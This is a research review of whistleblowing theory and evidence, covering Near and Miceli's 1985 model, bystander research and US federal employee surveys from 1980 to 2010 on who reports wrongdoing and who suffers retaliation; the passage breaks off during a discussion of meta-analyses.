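# What Predicts Whistleblowing: Evidence from 1985 to the Disclosure of AI Safety Concerns

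## What whistleblowing is and how the 1985 model explains it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation by someone who works there or used to work there. An engineer who tells a regulator that her employer is hiding flaws in a reactor is a whistleblower. The definition most researchers use also includes people who report internally, such as a clerk who takes false invoices to the head of audit. Researchers in management, psychology and law have studied whistleblowers for about fifty years, and much of their work compares employees who report wrongdoing with colleagues who saw something similar and kept quiet.

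*Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, a 2009 review by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, cites a 2005 survey of American employees in which 31 per cent had witnessed misconduct by co-workers. Of those witnesses, 52 per cent had reported it to an authority and nearly half had not. A reporting rate should be based on the number of observers, meaning employees who believe they have seen wrongdoing, whether or not they tell anyone. Basing it on all employees gives about 16 per cent, which makes reporting look rarer than it is, because most of the workforce had nothing to report. A 2006 study of fraud, cited in the same review, found that tips, mainly from employees, exposed more cases than any other method.

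### The 1985 definition

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the American management scholars Near and Miceli proposed a definition and a model of whistleblowing that organised later research. The Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* calls the definition perhaps the most frequently used in the field. It covers who discloses, what they disclose, who controls the practice and who receives the report.

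A whistleblower is a current or former member of the organisation. Near and Miceli add that this person lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who ends a fraud in her own company is not blowing the whistle. Anonymous reports count. So do reports from people whose job is to make them, such as internal auditors, because a formal duty to report does not remove the pressure to stay silent. Their example is a US Defense Department auditor who said his employer had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

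A whistleblower discloses an "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" practice. The word "illegitimate" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority depends on its members and society accepting what it does. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, but the practice lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it. Because the observer judges whether a practice is wrong, a sincere report can count as whistleblowing even if the observer turns out to be mistaken. A suggestion for improving a legitimate practice does not count.

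Whistleblowing therefore doesn't require a broken law, and Hersh (2022), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, finds that most definitions agree on this. An employee who warns of a lawful but dangerous product fits the 1985 definition if he thinks that selling it is immoral or that the company has no right to sell it. Thinking that the company has picked the worse of two acceptable plans is not enough. This distinction is hard to apply when the harm has yet to happen and colleagues disagree about how likely it is.

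To count as whistleblowing, a report must concern a practice the employer controls and must go to someone who "may be able to effect action". King (1999) points out in *The Implications of an Organization's Structure on Whistleblowing* that complaining to co-workers therefore falls outside the definition.

This definition does not include motive. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a rival definition that requires the disclosure to be a "moral protest" outside normal channels. That definition is harder to apply because, as Brotzeller (2025) observes, a whistleblower may have reasons besides doing good, and other people can only infer what those reasons were.

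### Internal and external reports

Scholars disagree most about who must receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. An internal report goes to someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, an ethics line or the board. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Farrell and Petersen (1982) counted only external reports as whistleblowing. Others also counted internal reports if the employee went to someone besides the immediate supervisor.

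The choice greatly changes the count. In a federal survey from the 1980s that Vadera and colleagues describe, over 78 per cent of the employees who reported something had gone to their immediate supervisor. Farrell and Petersen's rule would exclude most of them.

Near and Miceli counted both internal and external reports as whistleblowing. They argued that any report shows management that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it, and that this may be threat enough. They also included both because nobody had yet compared the two routes, and a researcher who excludes internal reporters cannot find out whether they differ from external ones. King adds that both routes begin with the same observation, rely on words rather than sabotage, and can provoke retaliation.

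Later evidence gives Farrell and Petersen some support. *Internal vs. external whistleblowers* (Dworkin and Baucus, 1998) examined 33 cases of employees wrongfully fired for reporting wrongdoing. Those who reported externally had worked for their employer for less time and had stronger evidence than those who reported internally. They also changed the organisation's practices more often and suffered more extensive retaliation. Dworkin and Baucus concluded that the two routes need separate theories. Because everyone in the sample had been fired, the cases cannot show how often either route leads to dismissal. The differences between the two groups are still a good reason to record which route each employee took.

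A doctoral thesis, *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing*, defines whistleblowing differently, as reporting wrongdoing to someone outside the group responsible, even if that person works for the same company. Under this definition, an employee who confronts only the wrongdoers is dissenting.

### Four decisions

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a process with four decisions. The observer makes two of them and the organisation makes two. For each decision, they list the conditions they expect to produce a "yes".

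| Decision | Who decides | Conditions expected to favour "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the activity illegal, immoral or illegitimate? | Observer | Personal values opposed to it; unambiguous evidence; a known conflict with the organisation's own standards |
| Should I report it? | Observer | Serious harm; a known channel; a belief that reporting will work and cost little; another job or emotional support; no other way to stop it; traits such as youth, self-esteem and initiative |
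| Should we stop the activity? | Organisation | Other ways of operating; a high expected cost of doing nothing |
| Should we punish the whistleblower? | Organisation | Little dependence on the whistleblower; a charge that looks frivolous; no substitute for the activity |

Many observers don't get past the decision in the first row. Someone who has only heard about a false invoice, or who is unsure whether the rules forbid it, has little to report. In this model, seriousness is part of the second decision. An employee can be certain that a colleague is padding expenses and still think it too minor to pursue.

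A known reporting channel affects the second decision because it suggests to employees that the leadership wants to hear about problems and that raising them is safe. A backlog of unanswered complaints or a colleague's bad experience can destroy both impressions.

On the organisation's side, the 1985 paper gives the example of a multinational company that has to bribe local officials to keep its sales offices open. If the company can't find a legal substitute for the bribes, it will resist change and has more reason to silence whoever objects. But a company that learns from an internal report that its product injures people may halt production, because the lawsuits that would follow an external report would cost more than the lost sales.

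The process can also repeat. An employee may report to an ombudsman, see nothing happen, and then go to a newspaper. Another may suffer retaliation and then report that as new wrongdoing.

In 1985, very little evidence supported the model. Almost all empirical work consisted of case studies, and there were no statistics on how often people blew the whistle or how often it succeeded. The prediction that men would report more than women rested partly on published case histories, most of which involved men. But men also held a wider range of jobs at the time, so they had more chances to see wrongdoing. One study had found that nearly all whistleblowers had emotional support from family or friends, but this means little without the same figure for people who stayed silent.

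Near and Miceli acknowledged these problems and warned that surveys would have others, since respondents must recall old events and guess at their own reasons. Survey tests began the same year with *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985), which used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees. The list of personal traits has held up least well; in 2009, Vadera and colleagues found mixed results for gender, age, tenure and personal morality, but more consistent results for features of the workplace and the wrongdoing.

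### Will it work, and who needs whom?

The model's account of motivation comes from expectancy theory, which the psychologist Victor Vroom published in 1964. A person foresees several outcomes of an action, and each has a probability (the expectancy) and a value to that person, positive or negative (the valence). The drive to act is the sum of the products:

force to act = sum over outcomes of (expectancy × valence)

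An outcome's valence depends on what the outcome leads to. For example, a whistleblower may want management's attention if it ends the wrongdoing, but want to avoid being identified if that leads to dismissal. Vroom calls the strength of the link between an outcome and its consequences "instrumentality".

Near and Miceli suspected that the two main expected outcomes, success and retaliation, do not have simply additive effects on the decision to report. They proposed that a belief in success may be a necessary condition. An observer who expects a report to change nothing would not go on to consider the risk of retaliation.

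They had two pieces of evidence. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal personnel system, had surveyed 12,000 randomly chosen employees, and 65 per cent replied. About 80 per cent of those who replied named effectiveness as one of the two factors that would matter most to them, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. Two smaller studies had found that whistleblowers' willingness to complain again was related to a perceived change in management's attitudes, but not to the retaliation they had suffered. This second finding is limited because the studies included only people who had already reported once, and so missed anyone whom fear had kept silent.

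The model's account of the balance of power between employee and employer comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. People depend more on the other party when they badly need what it supplies, and less when they can get it elsewhere. An employee with another job in view, a supportive family or a profession that backs dissenters depends less on the employer, so the model predicts that such people will report more. High unemployment in the employee's field should discourage reporting. Ambition should too, because a junior employee who hopes for quick promotion needs the boss's goodwill more than one who is ready to leave.

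The theory gives less guidance on age. Near and Miceli expected younger employees to report more because they have invested fewer years in the organisation. Later researchers used the same theory to argue that older employees are more powerful and have less to fear. Because the theory can support either prediction, confirming one of them provides little evidence for the theory.

Organisations also depend on their employees. An organisation that cannot easily replace an employee is less free to punish them. Large organisations can reassign almost anyone's work, so they would be expected to retaliate more and receive fewer internal reports. There was again little direct evidence for this. In one laboratory study, participants who played underpaid employees were more likely to fight back if they had learned that their position was critical, but only by less legitimate means such as working slowly.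 The experimenters did not test whether participants would report wrongdoing.

### Bystanders, exit and voice

Also in 1985, Dozier and Miceli published a different account of the observer's decision. They treated whistleblowing as prosocial behaviour, which is action intended to benefit other people, though it may also benefit the actor. They took the structure of their account from research on bystanders in emergencies.

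The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had started that research in the 1960s. Their model, as EBSCO summarises it, has five steps: a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept personal responsibility, decide what to do and then do it. This sequence separates judgements that the four-decision model combines. An accountant may notice odd payments, conclude that they are fraudulent and think that someone should act, but still do nothing, assuming that the finance director has seen the same figures.

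The experiments show how strongly other people affect these steps. In one, smoke poured into a room while participants filled in questionnaires. According to Macmillan, 75 per cent of those who were alone raised the alarm. The figure fell below 40 per cent with three participants in the room, and to 10 per cent when a participant sat with the experimenters' confederates, who ignored the smoke. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) found that people helped less often and more slowly the more bystanders they believed were present, even though the others were not there. They also found that personality did not predict who helped.

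It is uncertain how far the bystander theory applies to workplaces. Even for real public disputes, Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes a large study in three countries whose results contradicted the theory's prediction. Wrongdoing at work also tends to last for months among people who know each other, so they have time to find out whether anybody else has spoken up. Still, The Psychologist reports a military base survey with 3,288 respondents, which found that people who thought somebody else would report were more likely to stay silent. A proactive personality did predict reporting there, unlike in the bystander experiments. An earlier study of 22 organisations, *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing* (Miceli and Near, 1988), also got results broadly in line with the prosocial account.

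Neither account deals much with employees who simply leave. For that, researchers turn to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman describes two responses to an organisation in decline. Members can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and loyalty makes them more willing to try complaining before they leave. Whistleblowing is a form of voice, but the 1985 definition includes former members, so a person can leave first and blow the whistle afterwards. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, can prevent this by making it too expensive to speak.

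Loyalty has proved difficult to use as a predictor of whistleblowing. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, which implies that loyal employees keep quiet. But in the case studies available in 1985, most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal. They reported internally to protect the company and went outside only after meeting rejection and punishment. A loyalty score taken at that point would be low and would not explain why the person first spoke up.

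Both effects may be real. In *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing*, Somers and Casal (1994) studied a national sample of American management accountants and found that those with moderate commitment had stronger intentions to report than those with low or high commitment. However, they measured only intentions, and stating an intention does not carry the risks of reporting.

### The costs and benefits in one inequality

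The cost-benefit side of these theories fits into a single line. It is this text's own simplification, and none of the authors above proposed it. An observer reports if

(p × B) + M > q × L

where p is the chance that the report works, B is the value the observer places on stopping the harm, M is the moral satisfaction of having spoken, q is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss that retaliation would bring.

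In this example with invented numbers, two employees, Ruth and Daniel, have seen the same falsified safety test. Both give a report a 0.3 chance of working, value an end to the harm at 100 units and value the moral satisfaction of reporting at 10, so the expected benefit of reporting is 40 for each of them. Both also expect a 0.4 chance of retaliation. Ruth has savings and a standing job offer, so she would lose only 60 units if dismissed. Her expected loss is 24, which is less than 40, so she reports. Daniel supports a family and holds a visa tied to his employer, so he would lose 200 units. His expected loss is 80, which is more than 40, so he does not report.

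The two have identical consciences and evidence. With these numbers, anyone who stands to lose more than 100 units keeps quiet. Daniel would speak up if the chance of retaliation fell below 0.2, if the chance of success rose above 0.7, or if compensation brought his loss under 100 units.

M is the easiest term to underrate. Dungan, Waytz and Young analysed more than 42,000 responses to a survey of US government employees, and Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that moral concerns mattered more there than fear of reprisal. The inequality and the 1985 paper also treat M differently. If Ruth had only 20 units to lose, her expected loss would be 8, and under the inequality her moral satisfaction of 10 would be enough to make her report with no hope of success, whereas Near and Miceli's necessary condition predicts that she would stay silent.

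Other observers also affect the decision. If Ruth thinks a colleague will probably report anyway, she counts only how much her own report adds to the chance of success. If that falls from 0.3 to 0.1, her left side drops to 20, below her expected loss of 24, and she stays silent, as Daniel does. If everyone on the team reasons this way, nobody reports.

The inequality also treats reporting as one act, although each channel has its own chances of success and retaliation. Suppose that going to a regulator doubles both, to 0.6 and 0.8. Ruth's margin rises from 16 to 22, so she would do better to go to the regulator, while Daniel is further from reporting than before. The inequality has no term for a financial reward or for the harms of staying silent, such as guilt or legal liability. It also has no term for anger, whereas *The Decision to Blow the Whistle* (Gundlach, Douglas and Martinko, 2003)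 builds its model around how observers assign blame and what they feel about it.

The largest omission is the first of the four decisions, which comes before any of the arithmetic. Ruth and Daniel have already agreed that the test was falsified and that this is wrong. When employees disagree about whether a lawful product will one day cause a disaster, the first decision may be the hardest of the four, and B is a forecast that their managers can dispute in good faith.

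## Surveys of employees who saw wrongdoing

Testing the 1985 model requires answers from employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Case histories and court files mostly leave these people out because silence produces no record, but a survey of a random sample of employees can reach them. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981) reports an early and very large survey of this kind. The Board believed that nobody had studied reprisal in a large random sample from any organisation before.

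### Four surveys of US federal employees

In 1978 Congress made it illegal to punish a federal employee for disclosing lawbreaking, bad management, serious waste of public money, misuse of official power or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The last category can cover a danger even when no one has broken a law. Congress also told the Board to check whether the civil service was free of such reprisals. In December 1980 the Board sent a questionnaire to the homes of about 13,000 randomly chosen employees in 15 departments and agencies, which together employed more than 757,000 people. About 8,600 replied.

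The Merit Systems Protection Board repeated the survey in 1983, 1992 and 2010. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares the 1980 answers with those from 1983, when the Board surveyed the whole executive branch. *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) reports the results of the 1992 survey, and *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports those of the 2010 survey.

| | 1980 | 1983 | 1992 | 2010 |
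|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who replied | 8,592 | 4,897 | 13,432 | about 42,000 |
| Response rate | 66% | 65% | 64% | 58% |
| Saw wrongdoing in the past year | 45% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Observers who reported it | 30% | 30% | 50% | 65%, counting those who told only family, friends or co-workers |
| Reporters whose identity became known | 76% | 59% | 53% | 43% |
| Identified reporters who perceived a reprisal or a threat of one | 20% | 24% | 37% | 36% |

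The share of employees who said they had seen wrongdoing fell partly because the Board changed how it asked. In 1980 it showed people a list of ten activities, from theft of federal funds to waste caused by buying unnecessary goods, and asked which they had personally observed or had direct evidence of. In 1983 it began by asking whether they had observed any "illegal or wasteful activities", and showed the list only to those who said yes. People who see a list first remember things they would not otherwise have called wrongdoing.

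In the 14 agencies that took part in both years, the figure fell from 45 to 25 per cent. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that the new format had some effect but doubted that it explained the whole drop, because answers to most other questions had barely changed. Those stable answers suggest that the two groups of respondents were alike, but they are weak evidence about the format's effect because they don't show how many people the list had prompted. The decline after 1983 is easier to believe, since the Board asked the same question in 1992 and 2010.

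The surveys measure how often employees believe they have seen wrongdoing, because nobody checked whether it was real. In 1992, 35 per cent of observers chose "waste caused by a badly managed program" as the most serious activity they had seen, making it the most common answer. People can disagree about whether a programme is badly managed, and 70 per cent of those who chose this answer said that the waste had occurred outside their own workgroup, where they knew less about the reasons for decisions. One respondent counted the hiring of minority applicants under affirmative action as fraud and waste, and the 1985 definition still counts such a person as an observer. A single notorious fraud can also produce hundreds of observers in one agency, while many small frauds elsewhere produce only a few.

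### Why reporting rates differ

Reporting rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated among observers of wrongdoing or among all employees. In the 14 agencies covered by both the 1980 and 1983 surveys, the share of observers who reported was almost the same, at 30 and 31 per cent. Among all employees, the rate fell from about 14 to about 8 per cent because fewer of them said they had seen anything to report, not because they had become much less willing to speak up.

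The definition of a report matters almost as much. In 1992, 50 per cent of observers had told someone other than a relative, friend or co-worker, and 62 per cent had told anyone at all. The 2010 figure of 65 per cent also counts telling anyone, so it is comparable with the 62 per cent, not the 50. About 33 per cent of observers in 2010 had told their immediate supervisor, compared with 36 per cent in 1992. The Merit Systems Protection Board concluded that employees were venting less to people without power but were about as willing as before to take action that could lead to change.

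A change of wording may also explain some of the rise from 30 to 50 per cent between 1983 and 1992, the most striking change in the series. In 1983 the Board asked observers whether they had reported the activity "to any individual or group". For 1992, it published answers from a list of possible recipients, of which respondents could tick several. An employee who had complained to her supervisor about a wasteful contract might tick "immediate supervisor", yet answer "no" if asked whether she had reported anything. The Board treated the two figures as comparable and offered other explanations, including new legal protection and a management fashion for involving employees in solving problems.

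Nearly all of this reporting was internal. In 2010, only 0.6 per cent of observers had told the news media and 1.8 per cent a member or employee of Congress, while 5.1 per cent had gone to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The media figure is roughly 30 of the 42,000 people who replied, so even a survey this large provides very little evidence about the kind of whistleblower who appears in newspapers.

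Reporting rates also vary between workplaces when employees answer the same questions. In 1980 the share of observers who reported wrongdoing ranged from 22 per cent in one agency to 51 per cent in another. Differences in management may explain this, but agencies also differ in their staff and in the wrongdoing that employees could see. An agency that hands out grants, for example, offers different opportunities for wrongdoing from one that runs hospitals.

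These surveys all cover one employer, the federal government, which is unusual because its employees have had statutory protection since 1978 and its agencies have inspectors general. The 52 per cent reporting rate in the 2005 survey of American employees is close to the 1992 federal figure, but the two surveys did not ask matching questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### What separates reporters from silent observers

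In their 1985 study, Miceli and Near used a technique called discriminant analysis. It gives each observer a score by adding up several measured characteristics, each multiplied by a weight:

score = (w₁ × strength of evidence) + (w₂ × seriousness) + (w₃ × personal effect) + ...

The method weights each characteristic so that the average scores of two groups, here reporters and silent observers, are as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. A characteristic with a large weight helps distinguish the groups even after the others are taken into account.

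Observers were more likely to have reported if they had convincing evidence, if the wrongdoing was serious and if it affected them directly. The first two fit the 1985 model. The third fits less well with the idea that whistleblowers act to help others, though a person can object to a practice both because it is wrong and because it hurts them. The sample included nearly 8,600 people in 15 organisations. Both numbers match the Board's 1980 survey, so the study should be treated as a closer look at the same answers rather than separate confirmation.

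Respondents answered after they had decided whether to report. Those who had reported a colleague had a reason to remember the evidence as strong and the offence as serious, while those who had kept quiet had a reason to remember both as doubtful. Such skewed memories would produce the same pattern even if evidence and seriousness had played no part in the decision.

The 1992 survey gives some support that depends less on memory, because it breaks down reporting by the type of wrongdoing:

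| Most serious activity observed | Observers who reported it |
|---|---|
| Accepting bribes or kickbacks | 78% |
| Tolerating a danger to public health or safety | 78% |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 59% |
| Waste caused by a badly managed programme | 52% |
| Waste caused by unnecessary or deficient goods or services | 41% |
| Stealing federal property | 37% |
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 35% |

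Dangers to health or safety were reported more often than theft, even though theft is illegal and a danger may not be. This is one of the few survey results that bear directly on warnings of harm, but it comes from only about 115 people, the roughly 5 per cent of some 2,400 observers who named a danger as the most serious thing they had seen. The figure for bribes comes from a handful of people and deserves little weight. The safety figure also covers only dangers that somebody in a government agency was already tolerating. A risk that colleagues consider speculative might produce far fewer reports.

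In both 1980 and 1983, employees in the lowest grades were the least likely to report wrongdoing, and those in higher grades were the most likely. Among members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers, the reporting rate rose from 39 to 68 per cent between the two surveys. The power theory described earlier would predict that senior people report more, because their agencies depend on them. The Board gave a simpler explanation, that managers hear about problems in the course of their work and their employers expect them to pass these on.

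The personal characteristics are harder to interpret. In 1983, 34 per cent of men who had observed wrongdoing had reported it, compared with 22 per cent of women. The Board published these rates without adjusting for grade, so differences in seniority may explain part of the gap. The reporting rate was 18 per cent among employees in their twenties and 40 per cent among those in their fifties.

The Merit Systems Protection Board considered length of service more significant. The reporting rate was at most 31 per cent in every group with up to 30 years' service, but 42 per cent among employees who had served longer. Many of these longer-serving employees could retire on a pension and so had less to lose, which fits the idea that dependence on the employer keeps people quiet. The age figures fit it less well, because employees over 60 reported less often than those in their fifties, though they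 should have been at least as free to leave.

### How common retaliation is

Most whistleblowers in the federal surveys did not suffer retaliation, contrary to a common assumption that Near and Miceli (1996) examined in *Whistle-Blowing*. The share of identified reporters who perceived a reprisal or a threat of one was highest in 1992, at 37 per cent.

That figure combines threatened and actual reprisals. When the Board asked about each separately, 19 per cent of identified reporters in 1992 and 22 per cent in 2010 said they had actually suffered reprisal. In 2010, 44 per cent said nothing had happened to them as a result of reporting, and only 7 per cent said management had given them credit.

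The percentages also leave out reporters whose identity never became known. If these people suffered nothing, the risk for all reporters is

share identified × share of identified reporters who perceived reprisal

which gives about 15 per cent in 1980, 14 in 1983, 20 in 1992 and 15 in 2010. On this rough calculation, which is this text's own, the risk in 2010 was about what it had been 30 years earlier. Retaliation against people whose names were known had become more common, but fewer reporters were known. The calculation says nothing about what would have happened to employees who stayed silent. If they kept quiet because they had especially vindictive managers, their risk would have been higher.

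Respondents often reported forms of reprisal other than dismissal or demotion. Among the roughly 400 people who perceived reprisal or a threat of it in 2010, 64 per cent said that co-workers or managers had shunned them, 54 per cent described verbal harassment or intimidation, and 50 per cent reported a poor performance appraisal. About 15 per cent mentioned a demotion in grade. The law on federal employees forbids retaliatory "personnel actions", such as demotions and appraisals, so an employee whose colleagues shun her may have no legal claim.

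An employee may also see a poor appraisal as punishment when the manager considers it an honest judgement of bad work, and either could be right. The Merit Systems Protection Board listed this possibility among its explanations, along with real retaliation and managers who fail to explain their decisions. A survey of employees can't show which explanation is correct.

For dismissal, the error probably runs in the other direction. Surveys of current staff tend to understate the worst outcomes because they miss everyone who was permanently dismissed or who resigned under pressure. In 2010, 9 per cent of those who perceived reprisal said that their agency had fired them, compared with under 1 per cent in 1992. The Board found this odd because it had surveyed only current employees. If these respondents understood the question, they must have won their jobs back or found new ones in government.

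### Who suffers it

The surveys are less informative about which reporters suffer retaliation. Miceli and Near found that reporters were more likely to report outside the organisation when it appeared to depend on the wrongdoing and had threatened retaliation. The 1985 model predicts retaliation in the same circumstances.

Dworkin and Baucus's external whistleblowers, described earlier, suffered more retaliation than the internal ones. That doesn't necessarily mean that external reporting provokes retaliation, as is commonly believed. If threats drive people to report externally, external reporters will have worse experiences on average even if going outside adds no danger. Suppose an engineer complains to her manager, who threatens her job, and she then writes to a senator. In a questionnaire a year later, she is an external reporter who suffered retaliation. Only the dates of the threat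 and the letter would show that the letter didn't provoke the threat.

The 2010 figures show little sign that power protects a reporter. The Board saw no effect of salary, gender or age on how reporters described the consequences, although well-paid employees should have fared better if power protected them. The Board warned against relying on finer comparisons because there were so few cases, and salary is only a loose measure of how much an organisation needs someone. Anonymity looks like a more dependable protection, and employees appear to agree, since 80 per cent said in 2010 that being able to report without disclosing their identity would be important to them.

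Keeping an employee's name confidential gives limited protection. Inspectors general told the Board that wrongdoers can often work out who reported them from circumstantial evidence, especially when only a few people knew the facts. One advised employees in that position to let their names be used. An employee who can prove that her managers knew she was the source will find it easier to prove retaliation later.

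### Whether the law changed behaviour

Congress strengthened the 1978 law in 1989 with the Whistleblower Protection Act. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that Congress had found the first law was doing little to encourage or protect whistleblowers. The new Act lowered the burden of proof for employees who alleged reprisal. According to GAO, it also gave them wider rights to a hearing before the Board if they got no help from the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that takes up such complaints.

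The 1983 and 1992 surveys fall on either side of this change. Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999) compared them in what they called a "naturally occurring field experiment" on whether laws can protect whistleblowers. The comparison has no control group, because the Act covered federal employees everywhere at once. The evidence on the Act is also mixed. The share of observers who reported wrongdoing rose from 30 to 50 per cent, but the share of identified reporters who perceived retaliation also rose, from 24 to 37 per cent.

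The Act is a doubtful explanation for a rise of 20 percentage points, because most employees had not heard of their rights. It may have encouraged people to speak and then failed to protect them, or employees who knew about it may have begun to describe ordinary unpleasantness as reprisal, but both explanations require that employees had heard of their rights. In 1992, 87 per cent of observers said that their agency had never specifically informed them of their rights if it retaliated, and reporters were no more likely to have been told than silent observers. Kingsbury (1993), in *Whistleblower Protection*, similarly told Congress that 76 per cent of the federal employees surveyed did not know their whistleblower rights.

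Observers who thought that their legal rights would help them were no more likely to have reported than those who didn't, unless they also knew those rights very well. The decision to report may have come before this knowledge, since people who have decided to report, or who have already suffered for it, have good reason to read up on the law.

The years after 1992 are a better test of whether informing employees helps, because agencies did much more to inform them. In 1992, 79 per cent of all respondents said that their agency had not informed them of their rights. By 2010, after another law made training compulsory, 55 per cent agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights. The share of observers who went to a supervisor hardly changed, and neither did the rate of perceived retaliation, which was 37 per cent in 1992 and 36 per cent in 2010.

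Responses to retaliation did change. In 1992, 45 per cent of those who perceived it took no action, compared with 26 per cent in 2010, and the share who complained to the Office of Special Counsel rose from 2 to 9 per cent. Official complaint statistics therefore need careful interpretation, because a rise can mean more retaliation or simply more people who know where to complain. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*, on a later Board survey, notes that complaints about personnel practices had risen from 2,415 to 4,124 and that agency education programmes may have caused the increase.

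### Futility and fear

Both Acts tried to reduce the risk of retaliation, but silent observers cited fear of reprisal less often than the belief that nothing would be done. In 1980, 19 per cent said they had not reported because they feared reprisal, and 53 per cent because they thought nothing would be done. In 1992 the figures were 33 and 59 per cent. Only 10 per cent in 1992 thought that nothing *could* be done, so most of them doubted that anyone would act on the information.

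This supports Near and Miceli's suspicion that people may report wrongdoing only if they believe reporting will succeed, as does a comparison of 1980 and 1983. In the same 14 agencies, the share of silent observers who mentioned fear rose from 20 to 37 per cent, while the share who mentioned futility stayed at 53 per cent. The reporting rate did not fall, though it should have if fear had been the main obstacle.

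But the design of the 1992 questionnaire favours futility, because it split fear into three reasons and listed the expectation that nothing would be done as only one. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 33 per cent chose fear of retaliation at work, 28 per cent chose too great a risk, and 20 per cent chose fear that their identity would come out. The share who chose at least one of these could be anywhere from 33 to 81 per cent, depending on how much the answers overlapped, so fear may have been as common as futility. Futility is also the more comfortable reason to give, because it puts the blame on managers, whereas admitting to fear may feel like admitting to cowardice.

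In 2010 the Board asked all respondents, including those who had seen nothing, which concerns would affect a decision to report. The most common concern, at 74 per cent, was whether they had enough proof. Fifty-eight per cent cited doubts about whether the matter was serious enough, and the same share cited doubts about whether it was wrongdoing or a safety danger at all. Fifty-four per cent cited the belief that nothing would be done, and 37 per cent cited the fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many employees would hesitate at the first of the 1985 model's four decisions, before weighing any risk to themselves.

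When asked what would matter in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, 97 per cent of respondents chose a danger to people's lives, 90 per cent chose the prospect that something would be done, and 16 per cent chose a cash award. People may underrate money when they describe their own motives, so an experiment is a better way to measure its effect.

### Silence as a feature of the workplace

If many employees in one organisation expect a report to achieve nothing, the cause is probably the organisation rather than their individual characters. In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" to describe workplaces where employees normally withhold concerns. Employees learn from what happened to the last person who complained. Managers who never hear bad news may believe there is none, and so do nothing to end the silence.

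A related idea is psychological safety, which the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson described in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. The idea covers far more than wrongdoing, but it addresses only part of the problem, because team members can feel safe speaking up even if their manager listens and changes nothing. In the inequality set out earlier, safety lowers the expected loss from a report but does not change its chance of success.

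Some of the Board's questions were similar to Edmondson's measure, though it did not use the measure itself. In 1980, only 45 per cent of employees felt confident that their supervisor would not act against them for reporting through official channels. In 2010, 63 per cent agreed that their agency actively encouraged employees to report wrongdoing, yet only 42 per cent felt they could do so without making their lives harder, and 22 per cent expected praise.

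The Board classed 65 per cent of employees who felt safe to disclose wrongdoing as "engaged" in their work, compared with 19 per cent of those who did not feel safe. It concluded that a culture that supports whistleblowing also tends to foster engagement, but the same figures would appear if contented employees gave favourable answers to every question about their employer. Of the employees who said that their agency had taught them their rights, 74 per cent considered the legal protections adequate, compared with 14 per cent of those who said it had not. Good training may create confidence in the protections, or badly run agencies may both skip the training and punish employees who complain.

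The Merit Systems Protection Board advised managers to investigate any reasonable suspicion without demanding proof and to tell the employee what came of it. If the employee turns out to be wrong, the Board said, managers should explain why and encourage her to come forward again. This advice is sensible because employees' most common worry is a lack of proof. The surveys cannot show how many more employees would report if managers followed it, because the Board never compared agencies that had adopted it with similar agencies that had not.

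## Pooled studies and the gap between intending to report and reporting

The federal surveys cover one employer, and most other studies of whistleblowing are much smaller. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies on the same question into a single estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. It also lets researchers check whether the results depend on the method of measurement.

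The main difference in method among whistleblowing studies is whether researchers ask people what they would do or what they did. Anyone can read a scenario about a false invoice and say whether they would report it, but people who have faced that choice are hard to find. Oelrich notes in *Intention without action* (2021) that one research team needed four years to identify and contact 127 whistleblowers. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to report. Participants responded to scenarios in 117 of them and gave general views in 70, while only 30 studies dealt with past events.

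The intention-action gap is the difference between what people say they would report and what they actually report. People may overstate how often they would speak up and, separately, their intentions may have different causes from their conduct. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, a survey will overstate the reporting rate but can still correctly show which workplaces encourage reporting.

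### Intentions are easier to predict than actions

In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. In Oelrich's own survey of employees, the correlation between reporting and a company's compliance measures, such as a code of conduct or training, was 0.32. Differences in compliance measures therefore account for about 10 per cent of the variation in reporting (0.32 squared). If half of all employees reported and half worked at companies with strong measures, this correlation would mean that 66 per cent reported at those companies and 34 per cent elsewhere. The correlation between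 reporting and fear of retaliation was −0.09. If half of all employees reported and half feared retaliation, the reporting rate would be only 9 percentage points lower among those who feared it.

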